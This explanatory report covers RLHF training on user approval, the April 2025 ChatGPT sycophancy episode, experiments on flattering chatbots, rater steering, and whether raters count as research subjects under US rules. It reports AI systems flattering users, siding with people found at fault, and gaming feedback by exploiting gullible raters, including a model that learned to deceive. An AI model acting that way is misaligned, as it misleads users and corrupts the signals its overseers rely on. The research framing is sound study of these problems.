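In its second account, OpenAI made firmer commitments about releases. It said that it would test for sycophancy before each release, and that behavioural problems such as deception or unreliability could block a release even when user trials looked good. It also said it would give more weight to expert testers, sometimes invite volunteers to try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It did not promise to stop using thumbs-up data as a reward.

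#### What remains unknown

Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. The company said that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback was "likely amplifying" the shift. It had also seen ChatGPT's memory feature make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect.

To find out which changes caused the sycophancy, OpenAI could retrain the model with one change left out at a time, and then with different combinations, since changes that are harmless alone may do damage together. Testing three changes this way would take eight versions, including one with none of them. OpenAI has not published any such tests, or the weights it gave to each signal. The episode is good evidence that a model partly trained on users' approval can become sycophantic and still pass a large company's checks, but it does not prove that the approval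 data caused the sycophancy.

### What flattery does to people

Several teams have since run experiments on how sycophantic answers affect the people who receive them. The best known is by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They first tested 11 leading models, which endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. When the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

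They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in such a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves 25% more in the right than those whose chatbot did not, and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise make amends. The effects in the imagined disputes were at least about twice as large. Participants also wrote a letter to the other person, and 50% of those who had received approval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

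The study compared an approving chatbot with a disapproving one and had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from disapproval making people doubt themselves. This hardly matters in the imagined disputes, because the forum had already found the person at fault. But no outsider judged who was right in the real disputes, and some of the people the chatbot persuaded to apologize may have done nothing wrong.

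In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did include a neutral chatbot, and they followed people for longer. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal questions every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. By the end, the flattered group rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group. The flattered group spent as much time with other people as before. The difference in satisfaction is small and the measure was exploratory, but it would be worrying if the difference grew over months.

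The best counter-evidence comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by the economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026). About 1,500 people faced a series of decisions drawn from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, and only some of them then talked to a chatbot. If flattery pushes people to extremes, those who leaned in opposite directions should have ended up further apart after the chat.

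Users with opposing views ended up closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, even though 62% of the arguments the chatbot raised favoured the user's own side. The other 38% evidently included points people hadn't considered. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted that users would move further apart. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the share of supporting arguments rose to 77%, and users moved neither closer together nor further apart compared with people who had no chat.

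The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering chatbot with no chatbot, while Cheng and colleagues compared it with a franker one. Flattering advice can be better than none and still be worse than honest advice. The subject probably matters too, since a person dividing three dollars with a stranger has less pride at stake than one who has just fallen out with her sister, and can change her mind more easily. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) reports that novices working on technical problems corrected more of their mistaken beliefs with a less sycophantic chatbot.

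Knowing about flattery seems to help only somewhat. In the *Science* experiments, people trusted advice less if they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) compared simulated users who knew that a chatbot might be sycophantic with simulated users who did not. The informed users spiralled into false beliefs much less often, but some still did.

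### Whether people prefer the flattering system

Whether training on approval leads to flattery depends on how much flattery people want. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 398 people discussed policy questions or revised emails with one of four versions of the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini. One version had no special instructions, one was told to put accuracy before agreement, and two were told to flatter, one mildly and the other heavily. The table shows the results alongside those of the other three studies.

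| Study | What people compared | What they preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | An approving and a disapproving reply | The approving reply, which they rated 9 to 15% higher in quality; they were also 13% more willing to return |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, after trying all three | 54.6% of 500 people chose the flattering one |
| Naveed and Fain | An accurate, a default and two flattering versions | The accurate version seemed less respectful and satisfying; extra flattery brought no significant gain over the default |
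| Conlon and Schwardmann | A default and a more flattering version | The more flattering one seemed slightly less useful and enjoyable |

People apparently dislike being contradicted more than they like being flattered. They rate a system lower when it disagrees with them, but once it is about as agreeable as current products, more agreement doesn't raise its ratings. If so, training on approval would make an honest system more sycophantic, but only up to about the level of today's products.

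That is mildly reassuring, but it describes only the average user. The 2024 experiment showed that a model with information about individual users can respond to a minority with different tastes. The users who tried the April 2025 update also seemed to like it, although they may have liked something else about it.

The accurate version's unpopularity is the more troubling result, because that version was much more reliable. In a test of common misconceptions where users kept pressing for a wrong answer, it was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the default version and 8.7% for the heavily flattering one. The participants discussed opinions and emails, so they had little chance to see this difference. Someone who relied on the system for medical facts might rate it differently, at least after finding out how accurate it was.

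### How sycophantic current systems are

Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including leading products of September 2026 such as GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. There has been no significant trend in either direction since 2024, so the embarrassment over the April 2025 ChatGPT update does not seem to have made the industry's models less agreeable by this measure.

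Companies' own figures are more favorable. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic analysis that used an automatic classifier and found that its model Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations seeking personal guidance. The share was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Anthropic also describes Claude Sonnet 5 as markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6.

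These numbers can't be ranked against each other because the studies measure different things. A model that mentions more arguments on the user's side but doesn't give in under pressure would be sycophantic by the economists' measure, but might not be by Anthropic's. The breakdown by subject is still useful, because it shows that the rate for relationships, where sycophancy also harms people other than the user, is nearly three times the overall rate of 9%.

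### Approval as respect for users' choices

There is a reasonable defence of training on approval. Adults are entitled to decide what kind of conversation they want, and a thumbs-up is more direct evidence of what they want than a company's theory about what is good for them. If the developer overrides users' ratings, its staff will decide how frank or comforting a chatbot should be for hundreds of millions of people who never chose that staff. The people who picked the flattering chatbot after trying all three knew the alternatives. They mostly said that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, and it is not foolish to want that after a bad day.

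The defence fails where approval rests on a false belief. A user who gives a thumbs-up because she wrongly believes she has a hotel room has not chosen to be lied to. The defence is also weak where a reply harms someone who cannot rate it, such as the other party to a quarrel. And a thumbs-up for one comforting reply is not a considered request for a comforting adviser. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. What people reward in the moment can differ from what they ask for in general, and it isn't obvious that their momentary approval reflects their real choice.

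A deeper objection is that a system can change the preferences it is scored on. Williams and colleagues distinguish this from feedback gaming, their term for what happened in their own experiment. Their model exploited the ratings that gullible users were already inclined to give, but it did not make anyone more gullible. If a system gradually taught people to want flattery, their approval could not reveal the problem, because it would be sincere.

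Suppose a user at first rates frank answers 7 and flattering ones 6, but after ten flattering conversations she has grown used to flattery and rates it 9 and frankness 4. Over 100 conversations, a system that is always frank scores 700 points. One that always flatters scores 870 (60 in the first ten conversations and 810 in the other 90), even though it served her worse in every conversation by her original standards.

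In this example, weighing long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI has promised to do, would favor flattery. Training that looks at one reply at a time would favor the frank answer, since 7 is higher than 6, but flattery has the higher total over months. Weighing long-term satisfaction does help with the false hotel booking, because the user eventually arrives and finds no room, but it also rewards a system for making its users easier to please. Williams and colleagues tried training over up to ten steps of conversation and saw no significant increase in harm, though they attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

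Preferences change all the time, often for the better. A piano teacher hopes that her pupil will come to love music that bores him now, and we don't accuse her of manipulation. But the pupil usually knows that lessons may change his taste, and he can ask why one piece is better than another. The teacher also has some idea of what makes music good, apart from whether he likes it. A system trained only on approval has no such standard, so it would change people in whatever direction raised its score, whether or not the change was good for them.

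There is little evidence so far that chatbots change what people want from them. The closest evidence comes from the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which people felt better understood by the flattering chatbot over time, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations. By the end they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends or family. But feeling understood also rose a little with the neutral chatbot, other ratings stayed flat or fell slightly, and the researchers did not measure whether participants had come to value frankness less. The objection is still a strong reason not to treat approval as the final measure of success, but there is not yet much support for claiming that existing products have changed what their users want.

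To test whether flattery changes how users judge answers, a developer could randomly assign new users to a franker or a more flattering version of a chatbot, and some months later ask both groups to rate the same set of unlabelled answers. If the flattered group rated flattery higher than the other group did, the system would be changing the judgement of the people whose ratings train it. In the meantime, asking people in advance how frank they want a chatbot to be seems to respect their choices better than inferring it from ratings they give just after a compliment.

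## Studies in which researchers shaped the raters' answers

Researchers and developers can also steer raters by how they word questions, what they teach beforehand and which answers they keep. Some do this openly and on purpose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's choices match the formula that a training algorithm assumes.

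### Why the researchers wanted answers to fit a formula

Algorithms that learn from preferences use a formula for how people choose to infer raters' values from their choices. If the formula is wrong, the algorithm gets those values wrong even when every rater is honest and careful. Researchers usually try to improve the formula, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept it and changed the raters' behaviour instead. They wanted to change how people turned their values into choices without changing the values themselves.

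The raters compared short paths taken by a delivery van in a simple computer game. Most moves lost a point or two, a coin earned one point, reaching the destination earned 50 and hitting a sheep lost 50. The researchers taught all the raters these values, then tried to steer them towards one of two rules for choosing the better path. The "score so far" rule was to choose the path that had earned more points, and the "regret" rule was to choose the one that fell less far short of the best possible play.

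Suppose the van starts eight cells from its destination. One path makes a detour for a coin, scores −2 and ends nine cells away. Another heads straight for the destination, scores −3 and ends five cells away. The detour has the higher score so far, but the direct path has lower regret because the van can still finish with 43 points after it, compared with only 40 after the detour.

The two rules hardly differ when a rater judges a single chatbot answer, because there are no later moves to consider. The difference could matter much more for systems that carry out long tasks.

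### Showing numbers, training raters and rewording the question

In one experiment, the researchers showed raters each path's score or its regret, without telling them to use it. In another, they taught raters to calculate one of these numbers, corrected their practice answers and warned them against choosing by the other. These raters then answered a question such as "which path has the highest score so far?" In a follow-up, the researchers gave raters the same training but collected their choices in a new game about a spaceship.

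The last method changed only the question. A control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while other groups saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The table shows the share of choices that matched each rule, first in the control group and then in the group steered towards that rule.

| What the researchers changed | Raters per group | Matched score so far | Matched regret |
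|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on the screen | 39 to 43 | 48.6% to 75.3% | 55.9% to 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% to 75.5% | 68.8% to 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | 60.0% to 86.3% | 72.9% to 72.6% |
| Wording of the question | 9 | 54.8% to 65.2% | 69.9% to 68.7% |

Displaying numbers had a large effect. Training did too, except when raters had to apply the harder regret rule in a new game. Rewording the question moved choices about 10 points towards the score-so-far rule and had no clear effect on regret, which people already tended to follow. Researchers evidently can't always predict how a wording will shift answers. In a version of the game with random teleports, a question designed to encourage a third rule significantly shifted answers towards regret instead.

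In most of the experiments, steering the raters' answers helped the algorithm learn to drive the van well. The researchers could check this only because they had set the points themselves. Developers working with real preferences have no known correct values to check against, so they could make raters' answers more consistent without knowing whether the algorithm had learned the raters' values any better.

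The samples are very small. The significance tests were run on individual choices, although the 500 choices in a training group came from only ten people. The researchers also discarded many raters for failing a comprehension test or preferring a path that hit a sheep. In the training experiment they dropped 9 of 19 people from the control group but 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the groups may no longer have been comparable.

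In a survey afterwards, raters trained in the regret rule put their agreement with it at 6.3 on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), while those trained in the score-so-far rule put theirs at 4.2. Yet both groups followed their rule about 75% of the time, so training can apparently get people to apply a rule they only partly agree with. In the new game, raters again agreed less with the score-so-far rule but followed it more often than the regret rule.

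### Interviewing raters before they label

Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, tried to get raters to think of their own experience instead of teaching them a rule. The 104 participants, recruited in Canada and the United States, each judged ten invented social-media posts about immigration, religion or gender. The posts contained no slurs, and the team designed them so that people with different backgrounds would read them differently. One was "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable."

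Before labelling, 60 of the raters read a short scene, such as a heated town meeting about housing for migrants, and discussed it with an AI interviewer for up to five turns. An AI model then turned each conversation into a first-person story that the rater could reread while labelling. The other 44 raters labelled the posts without these steps.

The interviewed raters gave an average harm rating of 3.12 out of 5, compared with 2.78 for the others. They chose "clearly harmful" in 17.3% of their judgements, compared with 9.5% for the others. The interview may have helped them notice harm they would otherwise have missed, or it may have led them to think the researchers expected them to find some.

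Munir and colleagues argue against the second explanation because overall agreement between raters fell, whereas a shared hint should have made their ratings more alike. This is only partly convincing, since ratings would also spread out if some raters took the hint and others ignored it. The posts about religion are the most worrying case. Their average rating rose from 2.53 to 3.33 while the spread stayed roughly the same, so raters seem to have moved together. For posts about gender, the average barely changed but the spread grew, which fits better with raters drawing on different experiences.

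The AI-written stories are another weakness. The team checked 12 of them against the conversations and found that five contained something the rater's words did not support, so some raters were consulting slightly inaccurate stories about their own lives.

The interviews also burdened the raters, several of whom disclosed discrimination, insecure immigration status or religious hostility. An ethics board had approved the study, and participants gave informed consent and could withdraw. The team says it limited the burden by capping the length of the conversation, ending it gradually and not pressing people who said little about sensitive subjects. But the interviewer's published instructions, which made no exception for painful subjects, were to begin with the most specific or emotionally loaded thing the rater had said, and to ask for a concrete memory if an answer ran to 12 words or fewer.

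Munir and colleagues say that anyone who uses such interviews on a large scale should count the emotional labour as a burden on workers. They also warn that someone could use a tool that reliably shifts harm ratings to get the labels they want. They think the wider spread of ratings offers partial protection, but the results for religion suggest that ratings may not always spread out more.

### Discarding inconsistent raters

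A researcher can also change the result without influencing anyone, by choosing whose answers to keep. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many ratings do not express a real preference. One person scored the same exchange, in which a chatbot answered "Hello" with a greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor, and 0 to much the same request worded differently.

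To study the effect of inconsistent raters, researchers used *PluriHarms* (2026), a set of 150 prompts with 100 harm ratings each. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by how much the same rater's scores varied within random groups of prompts of the same size. A ratio well below 1 means that the rater gave similar scores to prompts on the same theme, while a ratio near 1 means that the theme made little difference. They split the raters into two groups at the median ratio.

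The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale, so removing the other half makes the labels stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues report that this filtering changed the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. They repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority verdict, with a score of 50 as the threshold for harm.

The 18.6% figure seems to combine two comparisons. Keeping only the consistent raters flipped 17 of the 150 labels, and keeping only the inconsistent ones flipped 11, which adds up to 28, or 18.7%. If so, removing the inconsistent raters changed about 11% of the labels, which is still a lot for a step many developers would regard as cleaning the data. Ghafouri and colleagues give no figure for removing half the raters at random, which would probably also flip some labels on which the raters were closely split.

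Filtering raters by this measure of inconsistency could also remove some of the most discerning ones. The prompts in *PluriHarms* deliberately range from harmless to clearly harmful. Suppose a rater scores five prompts about hacking at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because they differ that much in harmfulness, and her scores on other subjects vary about as widely. Her ratio would be close to 1, so she would look inconsistent, while someone who gave every hacking prompt a 90 would look reliable. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model.

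### Where instruction becomes manipulation

Whether it is acceptable to tell raters what to answer depends partly on why the developer asked them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about facts or community opinion, or have some authority to decide how a system should behave because they represent the public. A company can fairly explain its policy to someone hired to apply it and mark her answers against it, but doing the same to people recruited to speak for the public would defeat the purpose of asking them.

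Instruction means openly telling raters which standard to apply, and training adds practice and correction. Three questions help distinguish instruction and training from manipulation.

The studies differed in how much raters knew about the influence on them. The people trained in the van game knew which rule to follow, but those who saw numbers on the screen did not know that the researchers had chosen the numbers to steer their answers. Munir and colleagues' raters knew that the study concerned lived experience, but the interviewer had instructions never to name the seven topics it was probing, which included class, race and disability. *Label from Somewhere* (2026) describes a more open method, in which raters fill in a form about their own identity and perspective as they label.

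Raters in the van game could answer "can't tell", but the researchers excluded those answers. Trained raters could not say that they disagreed with the rule until the survey at the end, when their disagreement could no longer affect the data. A better design would let raters record both what the rule implies and what they would choose themselves.

Influencing raters may improve their judgement or only make it fit the model better. A reasonable test is whether raters would stand by their answers after learning how the researchers had influenced them. Training in score so far probably fails this test, because people had so many reservations about the rule. The training was open, so it wasn't manipulation, but failing the test would make the answers poor evidence of what people prefer. The interviews may have improved raters' judgement. Munir and colleagues could check this by explaining the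 purpose to their raters and asking them to judge the same posts again some weeks later.

None of these studies clearly manipulated its raters, though the interviews come closest. A developer that secretly used the same interview to get the harm labels it wanted would be manipulating its raters. If it then presented those labels as the public's views, it would also mislead everyone who relied on them.

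### The reply that no question is neutral

Experiments support the defence that some steering is unavoidable. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) reports an experiment in which people labelled the same tweets under five screen layouts, and the layout affected the performance of models trained on the labels. Telling raters what their answers are for can also change those answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed they were training a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they wanted it to have.

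Choosing a wording because raters understand it is different from trying ten wordings and keeping the one that produces the answer an employer wants. Researchers can measure how wording affects answers by giving different wordings to randomly chosen groups, and readers can allow for that effect if they know which wording each group saw.

### What researchers should report

Developers rarely publish the instructions they give raters. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, examined OpenAI's public documents since 2017 and concluded that disclosure about RLHF is insufficient. They object that raters are told in advance how to interpret "good" behaviour, and that developers filter out disagreements or reduce them to a single signal. Publishing the instructions would be an easy improvement. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) prints the exact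 instructions for its 3,603 raters in five countries, who were asked to follow their own opinions rather than an outside standard.

Reports should also describe pay, bonuses, time limits and penalties. A rater who could lose work over an unusual answer has a reason to guess what the company expects. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend offering an "unsure" option without penalizing raters who use it, and considering ways to pay raters that don't penalize them for thinking carefully.

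When researchers discard answers, readers need to know how many they discarded, which groups those answers came from, and whether the researchers set the rule before seeing the data. Ideally, readers would also see the results with those answers included. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report fairly candidly that they chose the pass mark for their comprehension test after looking at the scores, and that they dropped 33 of the 60 people in the experiment on wording. They also admit that they lost the record of exclusions from the experiment with numbers on the screen, and that participants in that experiment were mistakenly never shown the consent form. Their ethics board allowed them to use the data.

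Outsiders can check little of this in most preference data. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that the available datasets usually contain the prompt, the answers and the rater's choice, but do not reliably identify which choices came from the same person. A random code for each rater would be enough to link their choices, and repeated questions would then show how stable each rater's answers are. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 project.

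## Whether raters are research subjects under United States rules

Ethics boards oversaw both the van game and the interviews about immigration, religion and gender. Many projects that collect judgements of AI systems have no such oversight. In the United States, whether they need it depends mainly on the Common Rule, the federal regulations that protect people in research. Federal agencies adopted the rule in 1991, and the current version dates from 2018. Its drafters mostly had medical and behavioural research in mind, where it is usually obvious who is being studied. When a researcher pays 200 people to compare chatbot answers, it is less obvious whether those people are research subjects.

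### Whom the rule covers

A project falls under the Common Rule only if it is research, involves human subjects and has the required connection to the federal government. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", which can include development, testing and evaluation. A company that collects thumbs-up ratings only to improve its own product could argue that it isn't seeking generalizable knowledge, though this is harder to argue once it publishes a paper about its method.

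A living person is a human subject if a researcher obtains information about her through intervention or interaction with her, and then uses, studies or analyses it. She is also a human subject if the researcher obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information about her, even without contact. Information is private if she could reasonably expect that nobody was recording her, or that what she disclosed for a particular purpose would not become public. It is identifiable if the researcher can readily work out who she is.

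Interaction includes any communication between researcher and subject, so sending a rater two answers and receiving her choice counts as interaction. Intervention means a physical procedure, such as drawing blood, or a change to the person or her surroundings for research purposes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues intervened when they showed some raters each path's score to learn how seeing it affected their choices.

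The rule applies only to research that a federal department conducts, supports or regulates, which excludes most of the industry. According to Kaushik, Lipton and London (2023), in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, it binds institutions that accept federal funds or have agreed to follow it. Its scope has been narrower than that since the 2018 revision. Institutions promise to comply in a document called an assurance, and assurances now cover only research that the government conducts or supports, according to a summary of the changes by Geisinger, an American health system. A university with large federal grants can therefore run a privately funded rating study outside federal oversight, though its own policy may still require review.

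The Common Rule almost certainly didn't apply to Scale AI's marketplace, OpenAI's contracts with Sama or the ChatGPT update of April 2025. All were commercial projects, and there is no sign that federal research money paid for any of them. The rule could cover research on raters funded by a federal department, but not operational work for defence or intelligence.

### What review would give a rater

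An institutional review board (IRB) must have at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other tie to the institution. Before approving a study, it must find that the researchers have minimized the risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits, and that the choice of subjects is fair. It also checks the plans for consent and privacy. It must be especially careful with people vulnerable to undue influence, and the rule lists economically disadvantaged people as one example. A board reviewing a project like Sama's would have had to ask about graphic material and daily quotas before any rater read a passage.

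The rule normally requires informed consent along the lines of the Belmont Report. According to a brief by the Congressional Research Service (2026), a board may waive consent if the study poses no more than minimal risk, the waiver does not harm subjects' rights or welfare, and the research could not practicably be done without the waiver.

Review would not address all of raters' complaints. None of the criteria for approval sets a minimum wage. Under the rule, boards also should not consider the long-range effects of applying what a study finds. If a system learns to mislead its raters and later misleads the public, a board can consider the harm to the raters but probably not the harm to the public.

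### Exempt research

The rule exempts some low-risk research on human subjects from most of its requirements. Two exemptions are relevant to rating work. One covers surveys, interviews and educational tests if the researchers record the answers without identities, if disclosing the answers would not harm the subjects, or if a board does a limited privacy review.

The other exemption covers "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree in advance, under similar conditions on privacy. The interventions must be brief, harmless and painless, and the researcher must have no reason to think that subjects will find them offensive or embarrassing. The rule's examples include playing an online game and solving puzzles in a noisy room. The van game would probably qualify. Reading descriptions of child abuse clearly would not, but a researcher might try to present that task as a survey, because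 the survey exemption has no condition about offensive material.

The exemption for benign interventions also excludes studies that deceive subjects about the nature or purpose of the research, unless the subjects have agreed beforehand to be misled or left uninformed. A researcher who wanted to present deliberately false answers as ordinary chatbot output would need either that agreement or ordinary review.

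Kaushik and colleagues write that researchers cannot declare their own work exempt, because an IRB has to certify the exemption. This overstates the federal requirement. According to HHS guidance, the regulations do not require that someone other than the investigator decide whether a study is exempt. HHS has long recommended against letting investigators decide alone, because they have a conflict of interest. But it accepts that an institution might let them complete a simple checklist, file it and start work immediately. The regulations require an IRB to be involved only when the exemption depends on a limited IRB review.

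Institutions can be stricter than the federal rules. The University of Oregon's *Exempt Review Changes* describes a process in which researchers assess their own study before the university's compliance office verifies the result. A researcher who can't declare her own study exempt is therefore usually following her employer's policy.

### Information about raters and information from them

The definition of a human subject depends heavily on the word "about". Kaushik and colleagues argue that raters are human subjects when researchers analyse information about them to produce generalisable knowledge, but not when the information comes from them and concerns something else. For example, a rater who marks the nouns in a sentence supplies information about the sentence. The researchers may also hold her payment details, which are about her, but they do not analyse these to produce generalisable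 knowledge.

The table applies this test to three examples that Kaushik and colleagues discuss, and to the experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Bai and colleagues.

| What the raters did | What the researchers analysed | Human subjects? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote questions about a passage, some with a 15-cent bonus for each one that fooled a model | How the bonus task changed the questions people wrote | Yes |
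| Wrote seven truths and seven lies each, and gave their age and gender | How lying varied with age and gender | Yes |
| Judged a model's answers before and after training (Wen and colleagues) | How often the raters were wrong | Yes |
| Labelled parts of speech | How well a model learned from the labels | No |
| Chose between two replies from an assistant (Bai and colleagues) | How well the trained assistant behaved | Probably not |

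The same person can be a research subject in one part of a project but not in another. Anthropic's raters chose between replies, and some of them also answered the demographic survey, which collected information about them.

#### The symmetry argument

Researchers often label small datasets themselves. Kaushik and colleagues mention one team that hired raters to highlight the words that justified a label, and another that did the highlighting itself. More recently, for *Reasoning Shield*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had three AI safety researchers label 2,200 samples of AI systems' written reasoning for harmful content. This labelling was similar to the work OpenAI bought from Sama.

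Kaushik and colleagues argue that a task's classification should not depend on who does it, so if a researcher and a rater do the same task, either both are human subjects or neither is. They accept that contracts can give people different entitlements for identical work, as with union and non-union employees, but a contract doesn't change whether the activity is work or participation in a study.

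The symmetry does not settle which classification is right, and they give three reasons for saying that neither person is a subject. First, a researcher who labels sentences does not seem to be experimenting on herself. Second, her labels help build a tool for the research and are not the evidence under study. Third, if producing useful information while in contact with a researcher made someone a human subject, every member of a biology team would be one, which is absurd.

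The argument is convincing for labeling parts of speech, where the right answer doesn't depend on who gives it, but less so for preferences. Anthropic's researchers often disagreed with their raters, so they would have produced a different dataset, and perhaps a different assistant, if they had done the rating themselves. Developers often ask outsiders precisely because outsiders may have different preferences from their own. "I prefer answer A" is also, on its face, a statement about the person who says it.

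Coyne's distinction between the roles of raters helps here. A rater who applies the designers' policy to new cases is doing their work for them, so the symmetry argument fits her well. A rater whose choices serve as evidence of public opinion is more like a poll respondent, who is ordinarily a human subject when the poll is research. The same choice could therefore make a rater a human subject or not, depending on what the researchers want to learn from it.

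Another objection is that review exists to protect people from risk, and a rater may face much more risk than a researcher doing the same task. The researcher knows what the study is for, can change it, and probably has a salary. Kaushik and colleagues agree that rating work can harm people, but they want employment and workplace safety rules to address that harm. This is reasonable only where those rules protect raters, and freelance raters often have few employment rights.

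#### The wider view

*Beyond Fair Pay* (Shmueli, Fell and colleagues, 2021), a paper on the ethics of crowdsourced language research, takes a broader position. Kaushik and colleagues read it as suggesting that all such work is research on human subjects. The paper also points out that one rater can fill several roles in a single study, which makes it difficult to tell which data are about her. Treating every rater as a subject avoids this difficulty, and low-risk projects could still claim an exemption. But it adds paperwork for tasks as harmless as marking nouns, which could leave review boards less time for projects that might hurt someone.

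Universities disagree about this too. According to guidance that Kaushik and colleagues archived in February 2022, the board at Whittier College held that interviews about things, products or policies may not count as research on human subjects, and gave the example of asking students about cafeteria menus. Loyola University's board counted any project in which the researchers would publish the data and either interacted with people, for instance through surveys or assessments, or had access to identifiable private information.

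Asking someone which of two chatbot answers is better seems similar to asking about a cafeteria menu. Whittier and Loyola could therefore classify the same published study differently, with Whittier counting no human subjects and Loyola counting several hundred.

### Splitting a study in two

Suppose a federally funded team pays 200 raters to compare 20,000 pairs of chatbot answers. The team gives each rater a random code, trains a reward model on the choices and releases the dataset with the codes. On the narrow reading of "about", the team has studied chatbot answers rather than the raters, so it doesn't need review.

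A second team downloads the dataset and works out which raters reward flattery, which contradict themselves and whose choices suggest particular political views. This team has never contacted the raters and can't readily identify them, so it doesn't need review either. But if one team both collected the ratings and did this analysis, it would need to involve its IRB, if only to confirm an exemption, because it would be analysing information about people that it had obtained by interacting with them.

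The raters' experience is identical in both cases, so Kaushik and colleagues call this a loophole that lets researchers avoid oversight without changing how they treat participants. No independent reviewer checks what the first team told the raters, how upsetting the material was or whether the raters could stop. The random codes give raters some protection against misuse of the data, but none against bad treatment while they were producing it.

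Three teams collected language datasets from paid workers and released them with anonymous worker codes. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) then used those datasets to study the workers. They found that models trained on text from one group of workers did not generalize to text from another, and trained a model to predict which worker had written a given text. Kaushik and colleagues think that possibly none of these projects needed review, but that a single project that both collected the data and studied the workers would have. There is no suggestion that the teams divided the work to avoid review.

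If such predictions succeed, the codes would also be less reassuring, because software that can recognize a worker's style might match her written comments to posts under her real name. Data that researchers can readily connect to a person may be identifiable private information, and the rule would then apply again. The 2018 revision requires federal agencies to re-examine what "identifiable" means at least every four years and to look for new techniques that could identify people. Choices between A and B are much harder to trace than writing, but many raters also explain their choices or chat with the system.

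### Adding "releases" to the rule

Kaushik and colleagues propose adding "release" to the definition of a human subject, so that it covers people whose information researchers obtain through interaction and then use, study, analyse or release. A team would then need IRB approval before collecting a dataset that others could use to ask questions about the raters. Later teams would not need approval as long as they did not try to identify anyone.

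This wouldn't help if one team kept its data private and submitted two separate plans, one to study the answers and another to study the raters from anonymized records. For such cases, Kaushik and colleagues suggest that boards review linked studies together, an idea they take from work on drug trials. They acknowledge that this would be difficult in practice, because researchers would have to say in advance what they might ask of the data, and in machine learning the questions often come afterwards. They therefore suggest that researchers and boards decide early which new questions would change the project's status.

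The definition may not require a researcher to do more than obtain data about a person. The version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) covered a person about whom a researcher obtained data through interaction, without requiring the researcher to use or analyse it. The 2018 revision added those requirements. But Merrimack College's *The Common Rule*, a guide to the changes, says that the new words only clarified what federal officials meant by "obtaining" and did not change the definition's substance.

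If Merrimack is right, the verbs probably don't cause the loophole. Training a reward model plainly uses the ratings, and releasing them arguably does too. The first team avoids review because its board regards the ratings as information about chatbots. A board that interpreted "about" as broadly as Loyola's does would require review without any amendment, while one that interpreted it narrowly might not require review even after an amendment. Clear guidance on the meaning of "about", which Kaushik and colleagues also request, seems more useful than the extra verb.

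The amendment could also be too broad. Almost any dataset with rater codes can be used to answer some question about raters, such as who disagreed most often with the others. Boards would then review many of the harmless labelling projects that Kaushik and colleagues want to leave alone. Researchers could avoid this by deleting the codes, but then outsiders couldn't check whether individual raters had been consistent, which is already hard with most preference data.

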